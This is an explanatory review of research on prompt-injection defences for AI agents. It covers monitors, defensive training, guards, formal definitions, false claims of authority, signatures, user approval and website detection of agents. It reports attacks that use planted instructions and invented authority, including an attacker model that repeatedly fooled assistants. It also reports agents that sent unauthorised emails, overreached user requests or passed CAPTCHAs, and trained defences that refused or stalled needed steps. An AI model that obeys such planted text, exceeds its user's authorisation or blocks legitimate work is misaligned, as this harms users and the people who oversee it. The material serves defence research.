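Later systems try to block attacks without blocking the instructions a task needs. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this with written rules. When the agent proposes an action, the system finds the passages of outside text that a language model attends to most when processing that action. A second model, the monitor, then checks those passages for an injection, using the user's task and the proposed action as context.

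Ten rules describe what counts as an injection, such as a request for something beyond the user's task. Four more describe exceptions for agents that use tools:

- An instruction is not an injection if it leads to a tool call that the task requires.
- The same is true of any other harmless instruction that the task needs.
- Content from a source the user named counts as harmless. If the user asks the agent to read Alice's email, Alice's instructions are acceptable.
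- Another person's private details are not an injection unless the text tells the agent to leak or misuse them.

On AgentDyn, GPT-4o completed 48.3% of the tasks with this system, and no attacks succeeded. Without a defence it completed 53.3%, or three more of the 60 tasks. This result is far better than any filter's in Li and colleagues' tests, but Wang and colleagues used the fourth exception only for AgentDyn, so they partly adapted the rules to the benchmark. They also say some loss is hard to avoid because harmless and malicious instructions can look alike.

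The third exception could help an attacker because it treats a user who names a file as having approved everything in it, including a line that someone else added. Applied literally, the exception would also cover an advertisement on a website the user named. The monitor evidently didn't apply it that way to the fixed attacks on AgentDyn, but an attacker who knew about the exception could write text that seemed to come from the site's owner.

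Each check takes eight to ten seconds, so Wang and colleagues recommend checking only risky actions, such as running shell commands or using passwords.

### Training an agent to keep following useful instructions

Training a model to resist injections can also make it stop too early. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to change a user's password. The original model finds the verification code through its tools and finishes the job. After defensive training, the model stops and asks the user for the code, even though it was told to complete the task without help. The researchers found the same problem with two kinds of training, including the method behind Meta SecAlign.

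They suggest that the training examples include many cases in which the model should not follow an instruction in a tool result and few in which it should. The model can therefore learn to treat tool results as information but never as a reason to act.

Their method, RAISED, uses two copies of the same model. One is frozen, and it invents small tasks with working tools, many of which can be finished only by following guidance in a tool result. It solves the tasks, and then writes attacks to insert into the tool results, without seeing what the user asked for. The second copy learns to behave as the frozen one did before the attacks were there. Its training minimises this sum over every token in the solution, averaged over the tasks:

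L(θ) = Σᵢ D_KL( qᵢ ‖ p_θ(· | h′ᵢ) )

- **qᵢ** is the set of probabilities that the frozen copy gave to each possible next token when it solved the clean task.
- **h′ᵢ** is the conversation up to that point, either clean or with an attack inserted.
- **p_θ(· | h′ᵢ)** is the set of probabilities that the copy in training gives after reading that conversation.
- **D_KL** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets are identical and grows as they move apart.

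For simplicity, this example treats whole actions as tokens. Suppose the frozen copy gives a 90% probability to opening the inbox for the code and 10% to asking the user. If the trained copy gives 60% and 40%, the divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. If training has made it so cautious that it gives 10% and 90%, the divergence is about 1.76. The training therefore penalises excessive caution as well as obedience to the attacker. SecAlign's loss compares only a good and a bad response to a conversation containing an injection, so it does not directly train the model to keep acting normally when there is no attack.

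Dhouib and colleagues tested RAISED on AgentDyn with two small open models. SecAlign++ is the newer SecAlign recipe, used to train Meta SecAlign.

| Model and training | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed, under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B, original | 61.7% | 55.5% | 53.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B, SecAlign++ | 45.6% | 46.2% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B, RAISED | 60.0% | 55.5% | 1.6% |
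| Nemotron 3 Nano, original | 25.0% | 19.6% | 17.6% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, SecAlign++ | 22.2% | 20.7% | 7.8% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano, RAISED | 25.0% | 25.4% | 1.9% |

With Gemma, RAISED stopped nearly as many attacks as SecAlign++ and avoided almost all of the loss. This comparison is fairer than the one between Meta SecAlign and GPT-4o, because every row for a given model starts from the same original model. RAISED also worked on a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, where attack success fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

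These are the best AgentDyn results for any trained defence here, but the attacks were all fixed in advance. RAISED also inherits the original model's mistakes. For example, if the original model would accept a false account number that looked like ordinary data, this training would not correct that.

### Correcting a guard that blocks too much

A guard that checks each action before it runs can also be too strict. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained such a guard on pairs of cases with the same history but different next actions, one safe and one unsafe. They added harmless tasks that used the same tools so that the guard wouldn't learn to treat a tool, such as one for payments, as dangerous in itself.

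After the first stage of training, the guard judged 91.1% of unsafe actions correctly but only 69.3% of safe ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct judgements, and gave more weight to whichever kind of action the guard misjudged more often. Accuracy rose to 78.4% on safe actions but fell to 86.4% on unsafe ones.

On AgentDyn, an agent running on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B completed 73.3% of tasks with no guard and 66.7% with StepGuard, while attack success fell from 21.2% to 9.3%. When the guard was trained without the extra weighting, the agent completed only 60.0% of tasks, and attack success was 9.0%. The weighting therefore let the agent complete about four more tasks out of 60, with almost no increase in attack success.

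Zheng and colleagues report a 77.3% reduction in attacks and a 2.8-point loss of utility, averaged over AgentDyn and AgentDojo. On AgentDojo, the agent completed slightly more tasks with the guard than without it. On AgentDyn, the guard stopped a little over half of the attacks that would have succeeded, and utility fell by 6.6 points. The guard was much more disruptive on AgentHarm, a benchmark about harmful requests, where it cut the completion of harmless tasks from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues did not test attackers who adapt to the guard.

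AgentWatcher, RAISED and StepGuard all kept most of the agent's usefulness on tasks where PIGuard and CaMeL had failed, though their scores can't be ranked because each ran on different agents. A defence can therefore block most fixed attacks without blocking most helpful instructions. It is still unclear whether this holds against a persistent attacker.

### No marks for answering a detection prompt

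None of these benchmarks includes a harmless detection prompt that the agent is supposed to answer. AgentDyn's helpful instructions are to enter codes, follow links, download attachments and fill in forms, all to finish the user's task. NotInject's sentences are harmless text containing suspicious words, and the clean README files contain software installation instructions.

In AgentDyn, an instruction is worth following if the user's task can't be completed without it. A hidden request to include a certain word in a sign-up form doesn't meet that standard, because the form works just as well without the word. A defence could therefore get a perfect score on AgentDyn and still block every detection prompt.

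The newer systems would probably treat such a request as an attack or ignore it. AgentWatcher's rules class any request beyond the user's task as an injection, although their exception for sources the user named could allow this one if the user had named the forum. RAISED trains a model to act as if inserted instructions weren't there, and its examples of useful guidance are all steps a task needs.

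AgentDyn has tasks in which the agent fills in a web form, so researchers could add the forum's hidden request to one of them. They would then have to decide whether the correct answer includes the word, and they couldn't determine this from the user's request.

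## Arguments about whether text alone can show that an instruction is legitimate

The designers of a benchmark decide in advance which instructions are legitimate, but an agent has to judge from what it reads. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) compares two commands that an agent might find in outside content, "bake at 350°F" in a recipe and "email all data". Neither comes from the user, but if the user has asked the agent to follow the recipe, only the baking instruction is authorised.

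The right response to the same words can also depend on the task. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a product review that tells the reader to ignore the other reviews and call the product terrible. A translation system should translate that sentence like any other, but a system that summarises the reviews should not let it control the summary.

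### Defining injection by authorisation

Siu and colleagues define indirect prompt injection by who gave the instruction and whether the resulting action serves the user. An injection has occurred at step t if both parts of this condition hold:

∃ s ∈ L(x) : s ∉ S_auth,t  and  H_a(a_t, Tr_{t−1}, o₀) = 0

- **a_t** is the action the agent takes at step t.
- **x** is an input that the agent treated as an instruction when it chose that action.
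- **L(x)** is the set of sources that x came from, and s is one of them. The symbol ∃ means "there is", ∈ means "in" and ∉ means "not in".
- **S_auth,t** is the set of sources whose identity the system has confirmed at that step, such as a logged-in user.
- **o₀** is the user's objective, taken from the original request.
- **Tr_{t−1}** is the record of the agent's earlier actions and their results.
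- **H_a** is 1 if the action serves the objective and 0 if it doesn't.

The first part holds for both example instructions, because nobody has confirmed who wrote the recipe or the email. Baking serves the user's objective, so H_a is 1 and the recipe is not an injection. Emailing the data does not, so H_a is 0 and the agent has followed an injection.

Siu and colleagues call functions such as H_a oracles. These functions specify what a perfect checker would have to know, but not how to build one. Nobody can yet reliably trace an action to the input that caused it. A language model can judge whether an action serves the user's objective, but an attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

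The definition of an injection doesn't cover a violation that the paper itself describes. A user asks the agent to order ingredients for dinner, and the recipe page includes an instruction to use a particular payment card. Siu and colleagues call this a violation because only the user should choose the card. But they accept that paying with that card serves the objective, so H_a is 1 and the instruction doesn't count as an injection. Their formula for a secure action also allows the purchase, because it accepts an unconfirmed source whenever the action serves the objective.

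A stricter version of H_a could apply to each detail of an action separately. It would flag the payment card, but it would also classify the forum's detection prompt as an injection, because the requested word doesn't help the user.

### Contextual integrity and false claims

Even a very strict checker would struggle with the December bill. Paying it serves the user only if the money reaches the supplier, but the file contains two account numbers, and a written claim that the supplier owns one of them doesn't prove it.

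In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) develop this problem into a general argument. They start from contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy, under which sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. A doctor can send a patient's test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

The theory describes each exchange with five parameters, which Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply to an agent's actions. The last column shows their values for one of the paper's examples, an email asking for a travel refund.

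| Parameter | What the agent needs to know | Travel refund |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who made the request | An employee |
| Receiver | Who gets the result | The owner of the bank account |
| Subject | Whose data or interests are at stake | The company that pays |
| Information type | What data or action is involved | A refund |
| Transmission principle | What authorises it | The department head's approval |

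Suppose the sender writes in the email that the department head has approved the refund. The agent should pay if that is true and refuse if the sender made it up, but the email reads the same either way.

An attacker can supply a false value for any of the five parameters that would make the action appropriate if it were true. An agent that believes such claims will pay the attacker, but rejecting them all would also block refunds that the department head did approve. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian conclude that no fixed policy can stop every attack of this kind without blocking some legitimate requests.

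An attacker can also manipulate the agent's judgement of what the user would want, without changing the parameters. In another of their examples, an email asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting and may leave. Confirming would help the user if the story were true, but the agent cannot check it.

The paper's appendix proves a narrower version of the argument. The proof uses two situations in which the agent has exactly the same information. In one the refund is genuine, and in the other an attacker has produced the same evidence. The agent therefore pays with the same probability, p, in both, which means it pays the attacker with probability p and refuses the genuine employee with probability 1 − p. Retraining the model can change p, but these two error rates always add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. For example, an agent that pays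 80% of such requests pays 80% of the false ones and refuses 20% of the genuine ones.

### Tests with an email assistant

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested how current systems handle claims of authority. They generated 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause. One email in each pair contained a claim that somebody had already authorised the recipient's assistant to act, while the other had a neutral clause, such as a remark that an automated reply would be fine. None of the emails contained the override wording that injection classifiers look for.

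Two classifiers, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, could barely tell emails with the claim from neutral ones. Their AUROC scores were 0.43 and 0.59, respectively. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen email with the claim higher than a randomly chosen neutral one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Neither classifier was designed to detect such claims, so the result shows a gap in coverage more than a fault in how they work. Training a classifier on these emails might close the gap, but the classifier would then flag true claims of authority as well as false ones.

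The researchers then gave the emails to an assistant that could send replies. In half the tests, the user had asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have replied. In the other half, the user had authorised replies. The table shows how often the assistant replied when it ran on Llama 3.3 70B and on the version of that model trained with SecAlign to resist injections.

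| Model | Summary only, neutral email | Summary only, claim of authority | Replies authorised, neutral email | Replies authorised, claim of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

SecAlign's training made unauthorised replies much more common. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that the training may have taught the model to resist only certain patterns of wording, or may have conflicted with instructions allowing some actions, but they didn't test either explanation.

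The false claim itself added only three or four percentage points, and most of the unauthorised replies would have been sent without it. The assistant's instructions may have contributed, because they told it to send email without asking whenever that was appropriate and listed ordinary communication norms as one basis for deciding. A model could have reasoned that answering a polite request was normal. These figures are therefore better evidence that the models disregarded the limits of the user's request than that false authority fooled them.

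A separate test used 4,300 injections that people had written for a public contest. The user asked for a summary of the emails and a warning about anything suspicious. Neither model sent an unauthorised email, but the original Llama flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged only 54.6%. The two models would appear equally safe if judged only by attack success rate, although SecAlign users would receive far fewer warnings.

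Hermon and colleagues provide a possible explanation. Their benchmark distinguishes a model that treats planted text as data from one that ignores it. For example, a model has to list the universities in a document, and someone has inserted a question about which state Stanford University is in. A model that obeys the question answers "California", one that treats it as data adds Stanford to the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed such text 52.2% of the time and ignored it 3.5% of the time. With SecAlign's training, it obeyed only 0.7% of the time but ignored the text 29.0% of the time, and a model that ignores suspicious text can't warn anyone about it.

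That side effect may be avoidable. Hermon and colleagues trained a smaller SecAlign model further, to prefer handling planted text as data over ignoring it, and ignoring it over obeying it. On document editing, a task they had left out of this training, the model ignored 16.8% of planted text, down from 53.5%, and still obeyed less than 1%. They didn't test whether the model also reported more injections.

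Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also let an attacker model revise its emails to manipulate the context. The attacker obtained an unauthorised reply from Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for the original emails. It could try up to 45 emails per scenario, but its first one worked 61.4% of the time. The successful emails also worked unchanged on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases and on Gemini 3 Pro in 92.6%.

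Newer models have done much better on attacks that don't adapt to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an evaluation by Trajectory Labs in which all 720 attempts against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 failed. Those models had an automated check on their actions. The attacks had been tuned on the older Claude Opus 4.7, so the evaluation doesn't show what would happen if an attacker could keep revising an email for the newer models.

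### When the impossibility argument applies

The user had asked for a summary, and the sender of the email had no authority to change that request, so the unauthorised replies in these tests are not examples of the impossibility that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe. A tool filter that withheld the sending tool would have stopped every reply and, according to the researchers' labels, would not have blocked any legitimate action.

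The argument applies when the user leaves a decision to the content, for example by asking the agent to pay any refunds that the department head has approved. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads during the task. An attacker can then target the decision that the content is supposed to inform. Every task in AgentDyn is context-dependent.

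The proof also requires that the agent have the same information in both situations, so it may not apply if the agent can check outside sources. If the agent can look up approvals in a company database that the sender can't edit, it can tell a genuine refund from a false one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge this and don't claim that indistinguishable cases exist in every deployment. They expect such cases to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because attackers can keep inventing new stories while each form of verification covers only some of them. Their experiments don't measure how often real agents face such cases.

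Two other impossibility results concern how models and defences are built. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) argues that a model that represents instructions and data in the same way can't guarantee perfect separation between them, though it doesn't conclude that defences are useless. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. If similar prompts always produce similar rewrites and safe prompts pass through unchanged, the wrapper can't make every output safe. This result doesn't cover a system that rejects some prompts, because such a system doesn't meet one of those conditions.

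A better architecture might escape both results, but it would not help with the refund, because a careful human clerk with only the email and no way to contact the department head would face the same choice as the agent.

### Signed senders

Software can verify a message with a digital signature, which confirms who sent it and that nobody has altered it. This would expose a stranger who pretends to be the department head. *Protecting Context and Prompts* (2026) extends signatures to the prompts that agents write for one another. Each prompt carries a signature and a link to the prompt it came from, and a later prompt can add restrictions but never remove them. To forge a link, an attacker would have to break the cryptography, which is much harder than writing a persuasive sentence.

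However, a signature only establishes who an instruction comes from. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which confirms a party's identity, from authorisation, which determines whether that party may take a particular action. For example, an employee can put a valid signature on a false refund request.

Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Standing, Not Truth*, measured how much a signature helps when the sender is genuine but dishonest. They asked an agent to choose between two software packages. The publisher of the worse package had added a false sentence to its description, saying that the other package was no longer under development. The agent chose the worse package in all 72 cases. It still did so in 69 cases when a valid signature was attached, and in half of its replies it cited the signature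 as a reason to believe the claim. Presenting each description as the publisher's own statement didn't help either.

One proposal is to check a speaker's standing, meaning whether the speaker is entitled to make claims about a particular subject. For example, a publisher may describe its own package but may not announce that a competitor has abandoned theirs. Software can often check standing without knowing whether the claim is true, because the package registry records who owns each package. When the system removed only the sentences that failed this check, it stopped 130 of 131 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded and changed none of 348 honest choices.

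Checking a writer's standing doesn't catch a publisher that lies about its own package. The check also depends on a reliable record of who wrote each passage. The electricity supplier has standing to state its own account number, but the person who added a line to the December bill doesn't. An ordinary text file doesn't record who wrote which line, so the supplier would have to sign its bills. Until most suppliers did so, an agent that insisted on signatures would leave many genuine bills unpaid.

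### Asking the user

An agent that can't verify a claim can ask its user, who may know whether the department head approved the refund. This takes the user's time, and people tend to stop paying attention when they see too many requests. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of its requests. The company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one request contained an obviously dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

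Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had none of their own work at stake, so people protecting their own files might do better. But that wouldn't explain why the testers became less careful as they saw more requests. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may look more closely at plans, although many of those rejections could just mean that they preferred a different approach.

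Setting rules in advance so that an agent asks for approval less often has its own problems. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Some participants approved actions individually, while others first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

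The rules reduced the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but the share of excessive actions that were blocked also fell by 20 percentage points. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. Of the 245 excessive actions in this group, 148 went ahead, and participants had personally approved 133 of those 148. The simulated agent overreached without an attacker, so a persuasive injection might have made the requests even harder to judge.

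A request may also leave out the information the user needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can look harmless unless the user knows what came before it. If an agent asks whether to pay $120 to an account, few users will know from memory whether the account belongs to their electricity supplier. The agent would have to show where it found the account number, or compare it with an earlier bill.

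Users can also prevent some mistakes by stating clear limits at the start. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 100 scenarios in which a colleague's email asked the agent to do a permitted task and also to send an outsider a message that nobody had approved. GPT-5.2 sent the message in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that all outside communication needed approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two.

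A record of what the user normally delegates also helps. In another test, the agent received a request that went beyond its assignment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 carried it out 29.9% of the time when it had no history with the sender, but 7.0% of the time after a series of ordinary requests. The rate for GPT-5.4 fell less, from 36.2% to 24.5%. An attacker who took part in those early exchanges could use them to change what the agent treats as normal.

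### Limiting what an action can do

A company can also limit the harm from an agent's mistakes without relying on the agent to recognise false claims. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie, so the employer limits the size of a refund and uses other systems to look for fraud. ChatGPT has a similar safeguard for private information. If the model is about to send something from a conversation to a third party, the software either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

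These limits don't require the agent to know who is telling the truth, so the impossibility argument doesn't undermine them. But they don't improve the agent's judgement either. With a limit of $200, a false claim for $150 still succeeds, and an employee with a genuine $900 claim has to wait for a person to review it.

Someone also has to set and maintain the limits. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but hard to maintain, because someone must configure each new capability. The restrictions can also block steps that a task unexpectedly needs, as several defences did on AgentDyn.

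### A rule for deciding

Whether to follow an uncertain instruction depends on what the agent stands to gain or lose for its user. Let p be the probability that the instruction is legitimate, b the benefit of following it if it is, and h the harm of following it if it isn't. Ignoring it counts as zero. The expected value of following it is:

pb − (1 − p)h

This is positive, and the agent should follow the instruction, when:

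p > h / (b + h)

Suppose 95% of the instructions an agent receives are legitimate, and following a legitimate one is worth 1. If following a malicious one would do harm of 2, the threshold for following an instruction is a 2/3 chance (about 67%) that it is legitimate, so 95% is enough. If the harm would be 50, the threshold rises to 50/51, or about 98%, and 95% is too low. The evidence is equally strong in both cases, but a wrong word in a calendar entry does much less harm than a payment to a thief. At 95%, the agent should follow an instruction only if the possible harm is less than 19 times the benefit.

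Hermon and colleagues derive the same rule as a threshold for filtering out suspicious text. They conclude that no single threshold can suit every deployment. A more capable model can estimate p more accurately, but it can't determine how much a mistake would harm a particular user.

Horvitz used a threshold of this kind in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) for LookOut, an assistant that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead, depending on how likely it was that the user wanted an appointment. The expected values below add the option of asking to the example above. They assume that interrupting the user subtracts 0.2, an invented figure, and that the user approves every legitimate request.

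| Response | Possible harm of 2 | Possible harm of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instruction | 0.85 | −1.55 |
| Ignore it | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a user who is always right | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Ask a user who refuses 13.6% of malicious requests | 0.66 | −1.41 |

When little is at stake, the agent should go ahead without asking. When the possible harm is 50, asking is best if the user pays attention. But if users are as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, asking is barely better than obeying, and the agent should ignore the instruction. If a limit on the action, such as a spending cap, reduced the possible harm from 50 to 10, the threshold for following the instruction would fall to about 91%, and the agent could follow it without asking.

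The hardest number to obtain is p. LookOut only had to predict what its user wanted, and nobody was writing emails to deceive it. An agent faces people who will learn which instructions it follows and write more of them. The 95% is also an average over all instructions, and the share of legitimate ones may be far lower among messages that announce a new bank account. An attacker can also exploit a lenient threshold for small harms, since 25 successful requests that each do 2 units of harm are as bad as one that does 50.

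For a detection prompt, the result depends on whose benefit counts. Including the forum's word gives the user nothing, so b is zero and the threshold is 100%. An agent that considers only its user should ignore the request even if it is almost certain the forum's owner wrote it in good faith. If the forum's benefit also counts, say as 1, and being detected harms the user by 0.1, the threshold falls to about 9%.

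## Ways for agents to identify themselves without obeying hidden text

A forum owner who wants to know whether a visitor is an AI can put a visible question on the sign-up form, such as "Are you an automated system?" An agent can answer it as part of filling in the form, without obeying a hidden instruction. The owner can also bypass the language model and examine what the agent's software sends with each request.

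### When a form asks whether the visitor is an AI

An honest "yes" may cost the user something. The forum might reject the form, even if the user only wanted help with the typing.

Website owners still have reasons to ask whether a visitor is an agent. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that automated visits use up server resources, raise hosting fees and bring in no advertising revenue. But they also note that some owners may want to admit agents with a legitimate task, such as booking a train ticket. An owner who can't tell visitors apart has to admit or block them all.

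The answer also affects people who never see the form. Forum members may believe they are talking to a person, and job applicants who wrote their own answers may be competing with applicants who had an agent write theirs. Both groups depend on the form's owner to ask and on the agent to answer truthfully.

The agent could answer "yes", answer "no", leave the question blank, or stop and ask its user. Answering "no" would be a lie that the user never requested. A blank reveals nothing, but the form may not accept it. If the agent asks, the user can decide whether to disclose the agent or fill in the form personally. If the user tells the agent to answer "no", the user's wishes conflict with the owner's, and the agent's answer depends on how the developer trained the model.

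### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, covers instructions in tool results in some detail. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) gives such instructions "no authority by default", although a user can delegate authority to them. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature, for example, normally wants it to follow the project's README file. The model has to judge which instructions the user would want it to follow:

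- It ignores instructions that are clearly unrelated to the task.
- It follows instructions that are clearly intended and low risk.
- It asks the user about instructions that might be intended but could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, it makes its best guess and tells the user clearly what it assumed.

One of OpenAI's examples closely resembles a detection prompt. A web page contains an instruction for visiting language models to include a certain link in their response to the user, and the correct behaviour is to leave the link out. Presumably, a model should also leave out the forum's hidden word.

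In another example, a user pastes in an article that ends with an instruction to search the user's email and forward some of it. The model does the requested work, mentions the odd instruction and asks whether the user meant it. In the web-page example, the model silently leaves out the link. OpenAI's rules don't specify whether a model should report a harmless detection prompt or stay silent about it.

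A visible question about AI is harder to classify. It is related to the task because it is part of the form. A truthful answer is low risk on most forms. It is riskier on a form that rejects AI users, so the third rule would probably lead the agent to ask its user. OpenAI also wants a model to refuse to discuss confidential instructions rather than lie about them. By analogy, an agent that couldn't reveal what it was could leave the question blank.

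OpenAI's rules for its models give little support to an agent that discloses its identity for the public's benefit against its user's wishes. The 2025 edition bars models from acting on their own initiative as "an enforcer of laws or morality". OpenAI has since explained that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

OpenAI revised the Spec in August 2026 and again on 29 October. The October edition organises the guidance around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new texts and finds that the chain of command "remains fundamentally unchanged", so the approach to tool results is probably much the same. The new edition lists manipulation by third parties as one of three main sources of risk. Users can now override the principle that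 a model should limit and communicate the side effects of its actions. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026) emphasises that the Spec describes intended behaviour, which OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect".

In its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic similarly asks Claude to treat instructions in documents, search results and tool outputs as information to consider, not as commands. Claude should also never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, and should basically never deceive anyone it interacts with. That seems to rule out answering "no" on the forum's form. It is less clear what Claude should do when nobody asks, or when the question comes from a program that no person is watching.

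CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and tick-boxes that websites use to keep out bots, are an awkward case because an agent that completes one passes as a person, even if it never denies in words that it is an AI. Fayolle and colleagues found that Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, could get past every CAPTCHA they tried.

### Robots.txt and declared names

A website can publish a file called robots.txt that lists the pages automated visitors should avoid. A conventional program can fetch the file before the agent starts and skip the listed pages, so the language model doesn't have to read or obey it. But the file is only a request, and the owner can't use it to identify visitors.

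Fayolle and colleagues set up test websites with different defences and sent 12 tools to them, including six web agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern). The robots.txt file stopped none of the agents and only one other tool, Scrapy, a conventional scraping program that obeys such files by default.

The researchers had told the agents to visit those sites, so the result doesn't show what an agent would do if it chose its own pages. Also, robots.txt was arguably never meant for a program doing one task for one person. Earlier studies that Fayolle and colleagues cite found that the large AI companies' crawlers, which collect pages in bulk, generally respected the file. Several applications built on language models did not consistently respect it, and some crawlers ignored restrictions selectively or disguised themselves.

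A visitor can also declare what it is in the user-agent header, a line in each request that names the browser or program. OpenAI's crawlers identify themselves this way, which makes them easy to block. But the sender can write anything in that line, and an agent working in the user's own copy of Chrome sends Chrome's usual header even if it isn't trying to deceive anyone. In the tests, filtering by user agent stopped only Scrapy and, again, none of the six agents.

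### A signed request, step by step

A cryptographic signature makes a declared name much harder to fake. Web Bot Auth is a scheme for signing the requests that bots and agents send, based on a 2024 internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures. If a company's agent visits the forum, the process works roughly like this:

1. The company creates a pair of keys in advance. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key on its own website.
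2. When the agent requests the sign-up page, its software lists the details it will sign. These include the forum's domain name, the time and an expiry time.
3. The software signs the list with the private key. It adds the signature to the request's headers, along with the web address that identifies the company.
4. The forum's server fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy.
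5. The server rebuilds the list from the request it received and checks it against the signature. If someone has changed the domain name or the times, the check fails.
6. If the check succeeds, the server applies the owner's policy. It might admit the agent, limit how many pages it can load, or turn it away.

The language model takes no part in any of this, so the forum can identify it even if it ignores every instruction on the page. The expiry time limits how long a thief could reuse a copied request, and the domain name stops the thief from using it on another site.

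The signature identifies the company that runs the agent, but not the user or what the user has authorised. A missing signature does not mean that the visitor is human, because an agent posing as a person can leave it off.

Signing also suits some agents better than others. A company that runs agents on its own servers can protect its private key. Copies of an open-source agent on users' laptops can't safely share one key, since anyone who downloaded the program could extract it. Each user could have a separate key, but websites could then use it to track that person across sites.

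Of the six agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested, only ChatGPT Agent identified itself with signature headers. It still got stuck on the verification page of Turnstile, a Cloudflare tool that checks whether visitors are human. The researchers suspected something in its headers but didn't establish that the signature was responsible. OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, which didn't sign their requests, got through. Companies have little reason to sign requests if signed agents get through no more often than unsigned ones. In 2026 the researchers still described Web Bot Auth as a possible basis for future defences.

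### Recognising agents by their fingerprints

A website can try to recognise an agent that doesn't identify itself by its fingerprint, meaning the combination of technical details that its software reveals. Fayolle and colleagues collected three layers of these details from 1,383 visits in January and February 2026:

- **The network layer** includes the visitor's IP address and the company that operates the connection.
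- **The encryption layer** comes from the opening message of a secure connection, in which the visitor's software lists the encryption methods it supports. Different programs send different lists.
- **The browser layer** includes the screen size, the number of processor cores, and permissions for features such as notifications.

To find the most revealing details, the researchers scored how strongly a value v of attribute A identifies a tool t:

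V = P(A = v | t) × [1 − P(A = v | other tools)]

The first factor is the share of the tool's visits with that value, and the second is the share of other tools' visits without it. ChatGPT Agent always reported a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels and no other tool did, so that value scored 1. The most common encryption fingerprint for a person using Chrome scored only 0.38, because it appeared in 45% of those visits and other tools often sent it too.

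The researchers then trained a classifier to identify which tool had made each visit, or whether a person had. They used 80% of the visits for training and the rest for testing. The table shows the average over ten runs.

| Signals used | Visits classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Network | 59.6% |
| Encryption | 45.4% |
| Network and encryption | 80.6% |
| Browser | 93.1% |
| All three | 99.3% |

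Agents that ran on their companies' servers were the easiest to identify. ChatGPT Agent's encryption fingerprint was enough to recognise it every time. BrowserUse's cloud version and Skyvern hid their network origins better by routing visits through home internet connections, so only 1% or 2% of their addresses looked like data centres. Agents on the researchers' own machines shared a network with the human visitors and often shared an encryption fingerprint too, so the classifier had to rely mainly on the browser layer to distinguish these agents from humans.

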